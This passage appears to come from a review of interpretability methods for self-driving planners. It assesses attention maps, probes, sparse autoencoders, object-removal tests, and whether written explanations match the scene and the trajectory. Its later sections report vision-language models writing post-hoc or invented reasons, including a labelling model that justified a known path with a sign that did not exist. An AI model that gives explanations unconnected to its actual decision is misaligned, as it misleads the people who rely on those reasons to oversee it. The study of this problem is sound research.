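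The textbook planner brought no improvement when other cars steered at it, because UniAD did not predict that they would turn. A planner that depends on the forecasts should fail this way. The planner also left the route more often in turns, where UniAD's predicted road area often lacked the branch it needed to take.

Across all the scenarios, UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In these runs, the textbook planner completed the route 31 times, also hit a car 131 times, and avoided hitting a car but did not finish 20 times. Look attributes UniAD's crashes in the 31 runs to its planner rather than its perception. The study can't separate the two causes in the 131 runs where both planners hit a car, because Look did not run the textbook planners on the true positions of the other cars.

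The attribution is reasonable, but the two planners shared only the perception network. In closed loop they sent the car to different places, so UniAD's detector soon received different images. The textbook planner also started more slowly, reaching 2.2 metres per second after one second, compared with 3.5 for UniAD's planner, which may have given the detector more time in some runs. Driving more slowly doesn't explain the overall gain, though, because the gain was only 4.0 points in the scenarios where the textbook planner was much slower over the first four seconds, and 14.6 points where the two speeds were nearly equal.

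In those 31 runs, a hand-written program drove safely using UniAD's readable outputs, while UniAD's own planner did not. This is strong evidence that the necessary information was available in those outputs, but it does not show that UniAD's planner ignored the other car. The planner may have responded too weakly or too late, as Alpamayo-1.5 did with the obstacle in its lane. Measuring how much the detected car influences UniAD's plan would require keeping the planner and changing the detected car.

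In PARA-Drive, a planner limited to boxes collided about seven times as often as one that received the queries. Look's results suggest that a readable bottleneck may reduce driving quality less than this implies, at least when the planner checks explicitly for collisions. The comparison is imperfect, because Weng and colleagues used a learned planner and tested it in open loop, and Look's planners received more kinds of readable output.

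### Editing readable inputs in DriveInsight

An older study, *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), kept the planner and edited its readable inputs. Its model, DriveInsight, was built for the CARLA simulator. The planner follows UniAD's design, with one query for the car that attends to bird's-eye-view features from cameras and lidar and to structured inputs, including a map, a list of obstacles, traffic-light states, the car's speed and the route.

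The simulator supplied the map, obstacles, lights and stop signs. The researchers note that a model could predict this information itself, but they used the true values to simplify the analysis. Their experiments therefore show how a planner treats readable facts that are always correct, but they don't test whether a model relies on its own detections.

They set one input at a time to zero and measured the driving score.

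| Input set to zero | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None | 95.30 |
| Obstacle list | 94.86 |
| Map | 94.55 |
| Current speed | 88.61 |
| Bird's-eye-view features | 51.66 |
| Traffic lights | 49.74 |
| Target point | 32.64 |
| Route | 20.64 |

Removing the obstacle list hardly lowered the score, even though the list was accurate and fed directly into the planner. This is probably because the grid contained much of the same information. When the researchers hid random parts of the grid while the car drove, it was more likely to hit obstacles, even with the structured inputs still available. A passenger shown the obstacle list would have seen an accurate account of what was in the way, but the planner evidently depended much more on the grid, which people can't read.

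Removing traffic lights, by contrast, nearly halved the score. When the researchers changed a green light to red in the structured input but left the camera images unchanged, the car slowed and stopped before the line. In this model, the plan clearly depended on the readable light state.

The speed input also affected how the car drove, but it did not override everything else. With the reading fixed at 10 metres per second, the car accelerated noticeably and still steered around obstacles.

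These results have limits as evidence. The paper describes the effects of the edits but does not report how often each occurred. It calls the zeroing tests an ablation study but does not make clear whether the researchers retrained the network for each one. If they did, the table compares different networks and has the weaknesses of any ablation. If they did not, the table shows interventions on one network, which training would have prepared for missing inputs by hiding some at random.

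Zero may also be a poor stand-in for "no information". The score fell sharply when either the target point or the route was set to zero, yet changing only one of them to a different destination had little effect on the car's behaviour. The planner might treat a target point of zero as a sign that the car has arrived. That would fit the fall in route completion from 99% to 47%, and it would make the target point look more important than it is.

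### Changing what a network registers about one vehicle

UniAD's display draws each road user separately, so a test of the display should change one road user at a time. Guo and colleagues did this by removing single object queries from SparseDrive, whose design resembles VAD's. A limited search found no experiment that deletes, adds or moves a single agent or map query in a trained UniAD or VAD. In *CausalVAD*, Tang and colleagues build causal interventions into VAD's training, but that does not test which queries a trained VAD uses.

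The experiment closest to moving a single vehicle used models that receive lists of road users instead of camera images. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a model trained to imitate human drivers, another trained by reinforcement learning, and SMART, which forecasts the movements of several vehicles. They first trained linear classifiers to predict, from the models' internal features, which of 64 grid cells around the car a vehicle would occupy in one to four seconds.

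These classifiers gave the researchers a way to edit a forecast. For each cell, a classifier has a direction in feature space that makes that cell a more likely answer. Jeon and colleagues added this direction to one vehicle's features in an early layer and left all the other features unchanged:

g′ = g + α w

Here g is the vehicle's feature vector, w is the direction for the chosen cell, averaged over the forecast times, and α sets the edit's strength. They then used another classifier on a later layer to read the self-driving car's planned path.

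In some scenes, they moved the other vehicle's forecast into the car's path to see whether the plan would avoid that vehicle. In others, they replaced a wrong forecast with the correct one. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning model and 40 of 64 for SMART. So in about three cases in five, information about a single vehicle measurably affected the network's later representation of its own plan.

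That is better evidence of influence than an accurate forecast alone, but it does not show that the car would drive differently, because the researchers read the new plan with a classifier and did not have the car drive it. The classifier works with cells 12.5 metres wide, so it would miss small but important changes. It would also help to know how often a random edit of the same size changes the classifier's output.

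In a separate test, Jeon and colleagues removed vehicles from simulated scenes at random. When they removed all the other vehicles, the models left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though an empty road should be easier to drive on. The researchers suspect that the models had come to depend on the mere presence of traffic, because most of their training scenes contained several vehicles. A deletion test on UniAD or VAD could have the same problem.

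### An experiment that would settle the matter

To test whether a pedestrian displayed by UniAD or VAD affects the car's plan, a researcher could edit that pedestrian's query while keeping the camera images, speed reading and command the same. The test scenes should have a pedestrian near the car's path and come from moments before the human driver began to brake, because after that the speed and acceleration readings may already indicate the manoeuvre.

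The editing procedure itself needs a check. For written reasoning, Manalu and colleagues run a model's unedited text through their editing software and feed it back to the model, with the same scene and random seed. The equivalent here is to take out the pedestrian's query and put it back unchanged. If the plan changes, the software is at fault. After this check, the researcher would delete the query by hiding it from later modules, which is safer than setting it to zero, and would do the same for a similar pedestrian who cannot affect the car, as a comparison. The average displacement error between the plans before and after each edit would measure the effect.

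UniAD needs an extra step because its planner can also get information about the pedestrian from the grid. Deleting a query would leave this route open, so the researcher should also hide the grid cells around the pedestrian from the planner, first alone and then together with the query. With the invented distances from the pedestrian example, the possible results for the plan at three seconds are:

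| Edit | Plan depends on the query | Plan depends on the grid | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 m | 21 m | 21 m |
| Delete the query | 30 m | 21 m | 21 m |
| Hide the grid cells | 21 m | 30 m | 21 m |
| Do both | 30 m | 30 m | 30 m |

In the last column, neither deletion changes the plan by itself, so only the combined edit reveals that the planner uses these sources.

In UniAD, the deletion has to come before the forecasting module, because that module passes information about the pedestrian into the car's own query. The deletion will also change the predicted occupancy, so the researcher should record the plan both before and after the occupancy correction. The test is simpler in VAD, whose planner has no direct access to the grid. But other queries may contain information about the same pedestrian, so the researcher should also try deleting every query that decodes to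 a nearby position.

Even a large effect would show only that the query affected the plan. To test whether the box reflects what the planner used, a researcher could change the query just enough to move the displayed pedestrian from the lane to the pavement, then compare the result with that of an equally large edit that leaves the box unchanged. If the plan responds to the first edit and hardly to the second, the box fairly represents what the planner used. If only the second edit changes the plan, the box may be accurate, but the planner is using something the display does not show.

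The same approach would work for map lines, preferably where the road bends. Trained versions of UniAD and VAD are publicly available, so researchers could run the open-loop part of this experiment without training a new network.

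## Heat maps, probes and internal features

UniAD and VAD display only what their designers trained them to display, but researchers can also examine a planner without those outputs. They can make a heat map for nearly any planner that takes in images, or use other methods to recover information from unlabelled vectors inside the network. Either kind of result can look convincing even if what it shows had little influence on the plan.

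### Gradients, attention and two early checks

The oldest kind of heat map uses gradients. Let y be one number from the plan, such as the distance covered after three seconds, and xᵢ the brightness of pixel i. The map colours each pixel according to

|∂y / ∂xᵢ|

which is how fast y changes when that pixel changes slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the value for every pixel, so the method is cheap. But it measures only the effect of tiny changes. In the invented pedestrian example, darkening one pixel of the pedestrian's coat might leave the plan at 21 metres, although removing the whole pedestrian would move it to 30. The map would then be blank at the object that caused the braking.

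An attention map shows how much weight the network gives each part of its input when it combines them. These weights are a convenient explanation because the network already computes them, but later layers may cancel the contribution of a region with a large weight.

In one of the first studies of attention in driving networks, Kim and Canny (2017) trained a network with attention to steer from camera images. They then masked the attended regions one at a time and checked whether the steering prediction changed. Masking some regions made no difference, so they removed those regions from the displayed map. Because the masking was an intervention, the filtered map was better evidence of what influenced the steering than the raw map. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, point out that Kim and Canny's attention maps often highlighted areas with no objects in them.

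In 2018 Adebayo and co-authors proposed "sanity checks" for gradient-based maps of image classifiers. One check replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, which should completely change any map that explains what the network learned. Plain gradients passed, but some popular refinements produced nearly the same picture as before, because they mostly traced the edges in the image. This problem is serious for driving, where the strongest edges often belong to lane markings and vehicles, so a map that only detected edges would look sensible to a passenger. Passing the check shows only that the map depends on the trained weights.

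### Attention weights against object removal

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez ran a much larger test of attention on PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives a list of nearby objects instead of camera images. They could therefore remove a car cleanly by deleting its entry. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed each object in turn and measured the change in planned speed, Δv, and the average displacement of the planned path, ADE. An object's relevance was

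R = max(Δv / 2.0 m/s, ADE / 1.5 m)

and the object counted as relevant if R was greater than 1. The two limits come from a control. Shuffling the order of the list should not affect the plan, but it does, and 99% of the changes it causes are smaller than these limits.

They then ranked the objects by attention weight, found the first sharp drop in weight, and counted every object above it as relevant according to attention. The table gives results for weights summed over all layers. The last column covers scenes in which only one object was above the drop.

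| Road | Relevant objects found, when there was one | Relevant objects found, when there were two | Picked object was relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane, straight | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% |
| Several lanes, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Single lane, intersection | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Several lanes, intersection | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

These figures make attention look better than it is, because the last column uses a different threshold from the other two, and each threshold is the most favourable one for its purpose.

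Attention tended to pick the car directly ahead. On a single-lane road that car is usually the only one that can matter, so attention rarely misses a relevant object there. But about three times in four, removing the car it picked hardly changed the plan. In one intersection scene, attention picked a car ahead that was leaving the junction and missed one crossing the planned path. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suspect that this tendency comes from training, since PlanT 2.0 learned to imitate a rule-based driver that sets its speed according to the vehicle in front.

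Some of the false alarms may be real influences, because a car that changed the planned speed by 1.5 metres per second would count as irrelevant under these limits. Removing one object at a time also misses cases in which either of two objects would be enough to make the planner brake. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) avoids that problem by adding each object to an empty road. Neither objection explains why attention found only about half of the relevant objects when there were two.

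The UniAD paper uses attention maps to argue that the planner responded to two vehicles that had no bounding boxes. PlanT 2.0 is a different network, but its results are a good reason not to accept that argument until someone removes the vehicles and checks whether the plan changes.

### Heat maps of UniAD that predict its errors

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, made heat maps for UniAD, BridgeAD and GenAD by masking, with no use of attention or gradients. They divided the six camera images into small patches and searched for a set of patches S with a high value of

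F(S) = −λ₁ ‖P(S) − P(all)‖ + λ₂ ‖P(all except S) − P(all)‖

Here P(S) is the trajectory the model plans when it receives only the patches in S. The objective builds an explanation from two criteria that are also used to test explanations. The first term rewards patches that reproduce the original plan by themselves (sufficiency), and the second rewards patches whose removal changes the plan a lot (comprehensiveness).

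To test the maps, Yang and colleagues added patches to a masked image in ranked order and recorded how quickly the model returned to its original plan (insertion), then removed patches from the full image and recorded how quickly the model departed from that plan (deletion). They compared their method with RISE, which masks random parts of the image, and EAGLE, a slower search that ranks the patches without grouping them first. These are the results for UniAD.

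| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.735 | 0.340 | 26 minutes |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.776 | 0.154 | 21 minutes |
| EAGLE | 0.876 | 0.153 | 106 minutes |

The new method's advantage over RISE is unsurprising, because its search optimises almost the same quantities that the test measures. All three methods also use the same kind of mask, and a masked street looks unlike anything in the training data. If the planner reacts to the masking itself, the test will not detect it.

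A heat map also does not show how much the images matter in total. Yang and colleagues scale each map's values to add up to one before analysing it. Masking that moves the plan by 10 centimetres in one frame can therefore produce the same map as masking that moves it by 10 metres in another. Even if a planner depends mostly on its speed reading, the map would still assign all of the importance to parts of the image.

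Yang and colleagues mainly wanted to predict errors, so they reduced each map to three numbers, which measure how concentrated it is over all six images, how widely it spreads within each image, and how unevenly it divides between the cameras. They reasoned that a planner relying on one small region would be fragile. A simple statistical model used these numbers to estimate the risk that the plan would hit something. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a colliding plan gets a higher risk estimate than a safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On scenes not used to fit the model, the AUC was between 0.76 and 0.78 for all three planners. A similar model based on the number and layout of visible objects reached only 0.55 to 0.61.

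The maps also helped identify plans that were far from the human driver's path. Yang and colleagues selected the 10% of frames with the highest predicted error, and 40% to 42% of these were among the 10% with the highest actual error. Random selection would give 10%.

A heat map can predict an error without explaining the plan. Suppose UniAD plans badly at night, and its maps are more concentrated then because most patches are black. Concentration would predict errors even if every map highlighted the wrong patches. The comparison with RISE also suggests this. RISE's maps of UniAD did much worse on the deletion test than the new method's, but the three numbers computed from them still predicted UniAD's collisions with an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.77 for the new method when both were fitted and tested on the same scenes. A faithful map may also not predict an error. If a planner relies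 on a pedestrian but brakes too late, a map that highlights the pedestrian is correct, but it looks the same as the map of a planner that brakes in time.

### Warnings in the vectors of UniAD and VAD

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to recover a fact from a network's internal vectors while the network itself stays unchanged. A linear probe estimates

probability of the fact = σ(w · z + b)

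where z is the internal vector, w and b are numbers the probe learns, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe works on new scenes, the fact is available in z, but the planner may not respond to the direction w.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a more elaborate probe called RiskMonitor. It takes the vectors that UniAD, VAD and two other planners decode into plans and forecasts, and predicts whether the plan will bring the car within a metre of another road user. This happened in about 8% of the nuScenes test frames.

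| What the monitor receives | AUC for UniAD | AUC for VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Only a rule that checks the plan against the forecasts | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| The plan's vector | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| The plan's vector and the road users' vectors | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| The same vectors, plus decoded boxes and forecasts | 0.90 | 0.91 |

In the NeuroNCAP simulator, Xiong and colleagues stopped the car whenever the full monitor predicted a high risk. UniAD's collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%, even though UniAD was already using its occupancy correction.

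UniAD and VAD thus contain information that their own plans are dangerous, but they still output those plans. The monitor was trained on the finished planner's mistakes, so it may have learned to recognise the kinds of situation in which that planner usually fails. For example, it could raise the alarm whenever UniAD drives fast in dense traffic, without any information about which car UniAD will hit. Its alarms therefore don't show that the planner detected a particular car but did not use that information in its plan.

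When a probe fails to find a fact, the fact may still be there in a form the probe can't extract, as the last row of the table illustrates. Boxes and forecasts improved the monitor considerably, although they should add little new information, since a planner computes them largely from vectors the monitor already receives. The smaller monitor probably could not work out the distances between the planned path and the forecasts by itself. The result also shows that boxes can be useful for a safety check even if they had no effect on the plan.

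### Sparse features and patching

A probe can find only the facts a researcher thought of in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that looks for recurring patterns without labels. It learns to rewrite an internal vector x as a sum

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

in which each dⱼ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and only a few of the strengths zⱼ differ from zero at any moment. The method is useful because a single number inside a network often responds to several unrelated things, while a feature may respond to only one. Researchers then look at the scenes in which a feature is strongest and give it a name, such as "car ahead". The name is their interpretation, and the autoencoder does not check it.

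*Activation patching* tests whether such a feature affects the plan. The researcher runs the network, replaces one internal value with its value from another run or with its average, and lets the computation continue. This is the same intervention as deleting a pedestrian's query, applied to a feature that nobody designed. If a feature causes the braking in the pedestrian example, patching in its value from the empty road should move the plan from 21 metres to 30.

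In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a small planner that receives a front camera image, the car's past motion and the intended route. The features formed groups that matched the intended route in 98.3% of scenes. The route is one of the planner's inputs, so one would expect to find it represented inside the planner. To measure the camera's role, the researchers combined images with different routes and motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. These shares depend on how much the chosen routes and histories differed.

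In the more relevant experiment, the researchers first edited images to turn a green light red, add a stop sign or add a pedestrian, and recorded which features changed. Then they returned to unedited scenes, raised each of these features by hand and measured the change in planned braking. If the planner uses these features to respond to a red light, raising the ones that rose when the light turned red should increase braking.

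The direction matched in 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.17, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. In one example, the edited red light changed the plan from driving on to a full stop, so the planner clearly used the light, but these features individually explain little of how it did so. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that some features respond to visual changes without a matching effect on braking.

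Using the features to correct the planner's choice among its candidate trajectories reduced its average displacement error by 3.44%. The same correction using the original vectors achieved 80% of that improvement, so the autoencoder made the information only slightly easier to use.

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, studied GTRS and iPad, two planners that score many candidate trajectories and choose the best. GTRS predicts separate scores for collisions, traffic lights, progress and other qualities, so the researchers could test which features affect which score. They used gradients to estimate every feature's effect, then replaced the most promising features with their average values to measure their effects exactly.

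In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was among the most active, although the car planned to go straight and the feature counted against that trajectory. The most active features in that scene were not the ones that contributed most to the decision, so a list of active features explains a decision no better than a list of detected boxes does.

Several "car ahead" features influenced the traffic light score. Motzkus and Bernhard think the planner learned a shortcut, because a car stopped close ahead often means there is a traffic light. The name "car ahead" may also be incomplete. If most scenes where one of these features is strong show a queue at a junction, the feature may represent the queue, and its effect on the traffic light score would be less surprising.

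They also set three features of GTRS to zero throughout the benchmark. The driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, mainly because the car stayed on the road more often and avoided more collisions, but its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538. These features clearly affect the plan. However, the researchers chose them for their influence on the scores, not because their meaning was readable, so the experiment doesn't show what they represent.

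Merely inserting the autoencoder also lowered the driving score from 0.524 to 0.496, even though it reproduced 99.5% of the variation in GTRS's internal vectors. The missing 0.5% evidently contained information the planner uses, which an explanation made only of the autoencoder's features would leave out.

Removing the rear camera image did not change iPad's features at all, so a heat map that highlighted a car behind the vehicle could not faithfully explain the planner's decision.

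### Following a removed object through the network

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) edited images and traced each change through the layers of Alpamayo 1, an earlier model in the same family as Alpamayo-1.5. They made 3,062 edited images from 210 nuScenes scenes by removing one object at a time and using an image generator to fill the gap with plausible background. The edits look far more natural than black patches, but the rest of the input was unusual because the model received a single still image from the front camera and blank images from the others.

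On average, removing a bus moved the planned trajectory by 0.66 metres, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Removing a red light moved it by 0.76 metres and a green one by 0.23. These averages make sense, but individual results often did not. In one scene, for example, the most influential object was a tennis racket.

The ranking of objects also changed when the researchers repeated the experiment with different random numbers. Only 39.7% of the objects in a scene's top three stayed there. Panda and colleagues conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object. Random variation is a simpler explanation, since Alpamayo 1 generates its trajectories from noise and a shift of a few tenths of a metre may not come from the edit. The accuracy results fit this explanation, because removing an object brought the model's best trajectory closer to the human driver's path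 in 49.3% of cases, which is close to chance. The shift between two runs on the same unedited image would be a useful baseline.

Inside the network, the researchers compared the vectors from the original and edited images using

δ = 1 − cos(h, h′)

where h and h′ are the vectors at the same place in the two runs. A value of zero means that they point in the same direction. In the vision part of the model, δ was slightly negative, at around one ten-millionth. The study takes this to mean that the edited region is more self-consistent than the original, but a cosine can't exceed 1, so a negative δ must be a rounding error. It is also strange that removing a visible object should leave the vectors at its position almost unchanged, which suggests a problem with the measurement.

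Differences appeared about halfway through the language model, mainly for buses and trucks. At the last position before the trajectory module, their median δ was only 0.0002, but the module typically amplified them by a factor of 47 to 106. A small internal difference therefore doesn't imply a small effect on the plan.

Panda and colleagues sorted the removed objects into four groups by whether the internal difference and the change in plan accuracy were each above or below their medians.

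| | Small change in accuracy | Large change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small internal difference | 33.1% | 16.9% |
| Large internal difference | 16.9% | 33.0% |

If the two measures were unrelated, each group would contain about 25% of the objects. The measures are related, but one object in six had a large effect on accuracy with little sign of it at the position the researchers measured. The researchers infer that the influence of these objects took another route. This is plausible because the trajectory module in this family of models can also use the language model's state at other positions. Inspecting one likely place in a network can therefore miss the information that changed the plan.

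### The obstacle that Alpamayo-1.5 registers and hits

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* is the most complete study of this kind because it combines a probe with interventions on the same scenes. Cercola and colleagues built paired scenes in the CARLA simulator, with obstacles 8 to 30 metres ahead. A linear probe detected the obstacle with an AUC of 0.998, but 58.1% of Alpamayo-1.5's sampled plans entered the obstacle's space. At six new sites with a different appearance, 65.0% of the plans did.

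When the model drove in closed loop, it had room to stop at the critical moments by braking gently, at 0.35 to 1.4 metres per second squared.

An inserted obstacle can look slightly wrong, so the researchers also used vehicles that were already in the recordings. In one version of each scene, the car ahead drove on as recorded, and in the other it stopped at a point it had driven past in the recording. In 24 scenes, Alpamayo-1.5 could avoid the stopped car only by braking. The stopped car affected the plan, slowing Alpamayo-1.5 by about 2 metres per second compared with the other version, but Alpamayo-1.5 still hit the car in 13 of the 24 scenes.

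To find out what controlled the speed instead, Cercola and colleagues took 120 real clips and removed or replaced one input at a time. The car's recent motion affected the planned speed about ten times as much as the cameras did, and swapping the written reasoning had the smallest effect. The pattern was the same in 120 clips of unusual events such as roadworks and dense crowds. Some of this reliance on recent motion is appropriate, as it was for VAD, because a plan has to start from the car's actual speed.

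Another experiment turned a vehicle stopped 8 metres ahead from lengthwise to sideways across the lane. The share of written reasons that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, yet the planned distance grew by 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changes the image, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the text, but it shows that the written reasons can call for a stop far more often without the planned distance getting shorter.

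The paper also reports that in 273 real driving situations, the planned distance correlated with the car's speed (0.65) but not with the distance to the object ahead (0.01). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of those objects were cars parked at the kerb. The driver had no need to brake for them, so a good planner would not use their distance either.

To check that Alpamayo-1.5 could produce a braking plan at all, Cercola and colleagues added a correction to each step in which it refines noise into a trajectory:

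xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt · v(xₖ) − ηₖ ∇E(xₖ)

Here xₖ is the unfinished trajectory, v is the model's own refinement, and E is a penalty that grows the further the trajectory extends past a safe stopping point. The last term pushes the trajectory towards a lower penalty, and ηₖ sets how strongly. The model's weights stay the same. In the table, the correction uses the exact position and size of the obstacle.

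| | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Plans entering the obstacle's space, original sites | 58.1% | 14.5% |
| Plans entering the obstacle's space, new sites | 65.0% | 6.0% |
| Runs that hit the stopped car when braking was necessary | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

At the original sites, all the remaining failures occurred with the obstacle 8 metres away, where some obstacles left no room to stop. Cercola and colleagues conclude that the model could have braked. The correction alone would not prove this, because a strong enough intervention might make almost any trajectory stop. But 20.1% of the uncorrected plans at the original sites already came nearly to a stop, so the model could clearly plan to brake without the correction.

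They then replaced the exact position with an estimate that a probe computed from the model's visual state. At the new sites, this reduced the share of plans entering the obstacle's space from 65.0% to 11.7%. The model therefore had most of the information needed for a safe stop but did not use it properly.

Probes trained on CARLA images failed in the other simulator, which renders reconstructions of real streets. After retraining there, the probe could tell a vehicle from an empty road more easily than a stopped vehicle from a moving one. The AUC of 0.998 shows that the obstacle's presence can be decoded from the model's internal features, but planning also requires information that the obstacle is stationary. Some of the planner's failures may come from missing information about motion, and not only from the weak influence of obstacle information on the plan.

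The full diagnosis covers one model, but a shorter test of Senna gave a similar result. Senna's decision was to slow down or stop in 12% of scenes both with and without the obstacle, although it often described the stopped vehicle. VaVAM, which generates trajectories from video without a separate speed input, entered the obstacle's space less often than Alpamayo-1.5 but had the same collision rate in closed loop. The models differ in too many ways for these results to establish a common cause.

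Every hazard in the study was synthetic, either a CARLA object or a reconstructed vehicle that the researchers moved or stopped. Real recordings contain few examples, because human drivers seldom approach a stationary obstacle at speed. Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of such frames in nuScenes, so a planner with this fault could still score well on that dataset.

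## Comparing written explanations with what the car sees and does

Researchers can also study written reasoning without editing anything, by recording the text, scene and trajectory from each run and counting how often they agree. They can check the text against the scene, for example whether there was a pedestrian when the text mentions one, and against the trajectory, for example whether the car stops when the text calls for a stop. Neither check requires access to the network's internals, so researchers can apply both to any model and to thousands of recordings.

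In the pedestrian example, suppose both invented models write "slow down for the pedestrian" instead of drawing a box, and both plan to cover 21 metres in three seconds. This design's weakness is that it would give both models full marks for agreement, although the text affects the plan only in the chain model.

### Reasons written by observers

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) introduced BDD-X, the set of dash-cam clips with reasons written by observers. The observers were online workers who knew US traffic rules, and Kim and colleagues asked them to imagine being driving instructors. The dataset covers 77 hours of driving and more than 26,000 actions, and *X-Blocks* (2026) describes it as a benchmark for explainable driving.

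Kim and colleagues themselves call these reasons post-hoc rationalizations. They measured agreement between two workers by scoring how similar their wording was. When both workers described the action identically, their reasons scored 201. A reason taken from a different video with the same action scored 137, about two-thirds as much. Much of the agreement therefore came from knowing the action, since "because the light is red" is a good guess for almost any stop.

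The text generator that Kim and colleagues trained on this data also had information about the action, because its inputs included the driving network's acceleration and change of course. They compared three versions: one used the driving network's own attention map, one learned a similar map, and one had no such constraint. Human judges rated the reasons correct in 62.4% of 250 clips for the first version, 66.0% for the second and 64.0% for the third. The unconstrained version did about as well as the others, and the version most closely tied to the driving network did worst. This fits Zablocki and colleagues' warning that people rate persuasive explanations more highly.

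*Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023) uses a later dataset of 9.5 hours of London driving with the drivers' own spoken commentary. Observers therefore don't have to guess why the driver acted. But a network trained on the recordings may brake for different reasons than the driver did, so even an honest commentary may not explain the network's plan.

### A labelling model that knows the outcome

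Driving VLAs need far more text than this. Alpamayo-R1 learned from about 700,000 annotations, and developers now often have a large vision-language model write the reasons. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers commonly show this model the path the human driver went on to take.

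To find out how seeing the car's future path affects the reasons a model gives, they chose 100 scenes in which the driver braked hard, stopped or turned sharply. They gave the same model two prompts for each scene. Both contained the camera frames, information about the car's motion and an instruction to work out a decision from the scene. The only difference was that one prompt also listed the car's recorded positions over the next five seconds.

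Two annotators scored the 200 texts without knowing which prompt had produced them, and then compared the two texts for each scene side by side.

| | Future hidden | Future shown |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with a serious invention | 29% | 50% |
| Preferred in the side-by-side comparison | 60.5% | 24% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. In one example, the labelling model was given the recorded path and justified it with a mandatory-turn sign that did not exist. Since the prompts were otherwise identical, the recorded path must have caused the additional inventions. The model often justified a known outcome instead of finding its cause.

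Huang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult scenes, so the 50% figure is not an estimate for a whole training set. Even with the future hidden, more than a quarter of the texts contained a serious invention. The annotators judged only whether each reason fitted the scene and made sense. The study calls their score "causal faithfulness", but a high score does not show that the reason matches the labelling model's own computation, let alone that of a driving model later trained on the text.

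These labels could distort later measurements of agreement. A driving model trained on them may learn to write whatever reason fits the path, so its text would match the trajectory better but describe the street less accurately. If the future is hidden from the labelling model, it may recommend a stop where the human drove on. A developer who pairs that text with the recorded path then teaches the driving model that its text and its path can differ.

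### Three hundred outputs from Alpamayo-R1

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, compared Alpamayo-R1's explanations with both the scene and the model's actions. They ran the model three times on each of 100 recorded clips, changing only the random seed, and found 42.5% overall fidelity and 48.3% consistency between text and action.

The first figure sounds like a measure of how well the text matches the scene, but it is the average of two scores. The score for the scene alone was 35.3%. For each output, Mayumu and colleagues calculated

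entity fidelity = (things both named and present) / (things named or relevant)

The list of things named in the text came from a keyword search, and the list of things present came from automatic labels of the recording. The other score, 49.6%, measured whether the trajectory matched the stated action. A stop counted only if the car's planned speed fell below 0.5 metres per second, and a turn counted only if the car moved more than a metre to the correct side.

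Alpamayo-R1 writes one sentence about one main cause, which the entity score penalises. Suppose there is a car ahead, another alongside and a pedestrian on the pavement 20 metres behind. "Keep distance to the lead vehicle" is a sensible reason, but it scores 33% because it names only one of the three things the score counts as relevant. The pedestrian is included because the scoring rule covers everyone up to 30 metres ahead or behind and 15 metres to either side. The study's most alarming result, that the text missed pedestrians in 94 outputs, depends on this rule. Some of those pedestrians may have mattered a great deal, but the count does not show how many.

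The automatic labels also cover only cars, people, trailers and trams, so they can't be used to confirm that a traffic light was red, one of the most common reasons to stop.

The rule for stopping has a similar problem. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared, needs about nine seconds to stop, but Alpamayo-R1 plans only 6.4 seconds ahead. A text that correctly describes the start of such a stop would therefore count as a mismatch.

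Mayumu and colleagues report that the trajectory matched the text in 62.1% of cases when the text called for stopping, 69.0% when it called for slowing down, and 100% when it called for keeping the lane or nudging sideways. They do not explain why all of these rates are well above the 48.3% average, but outputs without a recognisable action may have lowered it. The list of 78 mismatches is probably the most useful result, because in 50 of them the text called for slowing or stopping and the car kept going.

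Outputs with low fidelity also had larger driving errors, averaging 2.28 metres against 1.69. A crowded junction makes it harder both to list everything relevant and to plan a path, so this difference does not show that poor reasoning caused poor driving.

### Human labels and curved roads

*Drive the Thoughts* used human annotators instead of rules to examine 150 pairs of texts and trajectories from Alpamayo-1.5. The annotators first judged each text without using the trajectory and accepted 100 as accurate, safe and coherent. Most of the rejected texts made claims that the images did not support. The trajectory matched the stated manoeuvre in 74 of the 100 accepted cases. The researchers picked scenes for variety, so these rates don't describe ordinary driving. One annotator also labelled most of the pairs alone.

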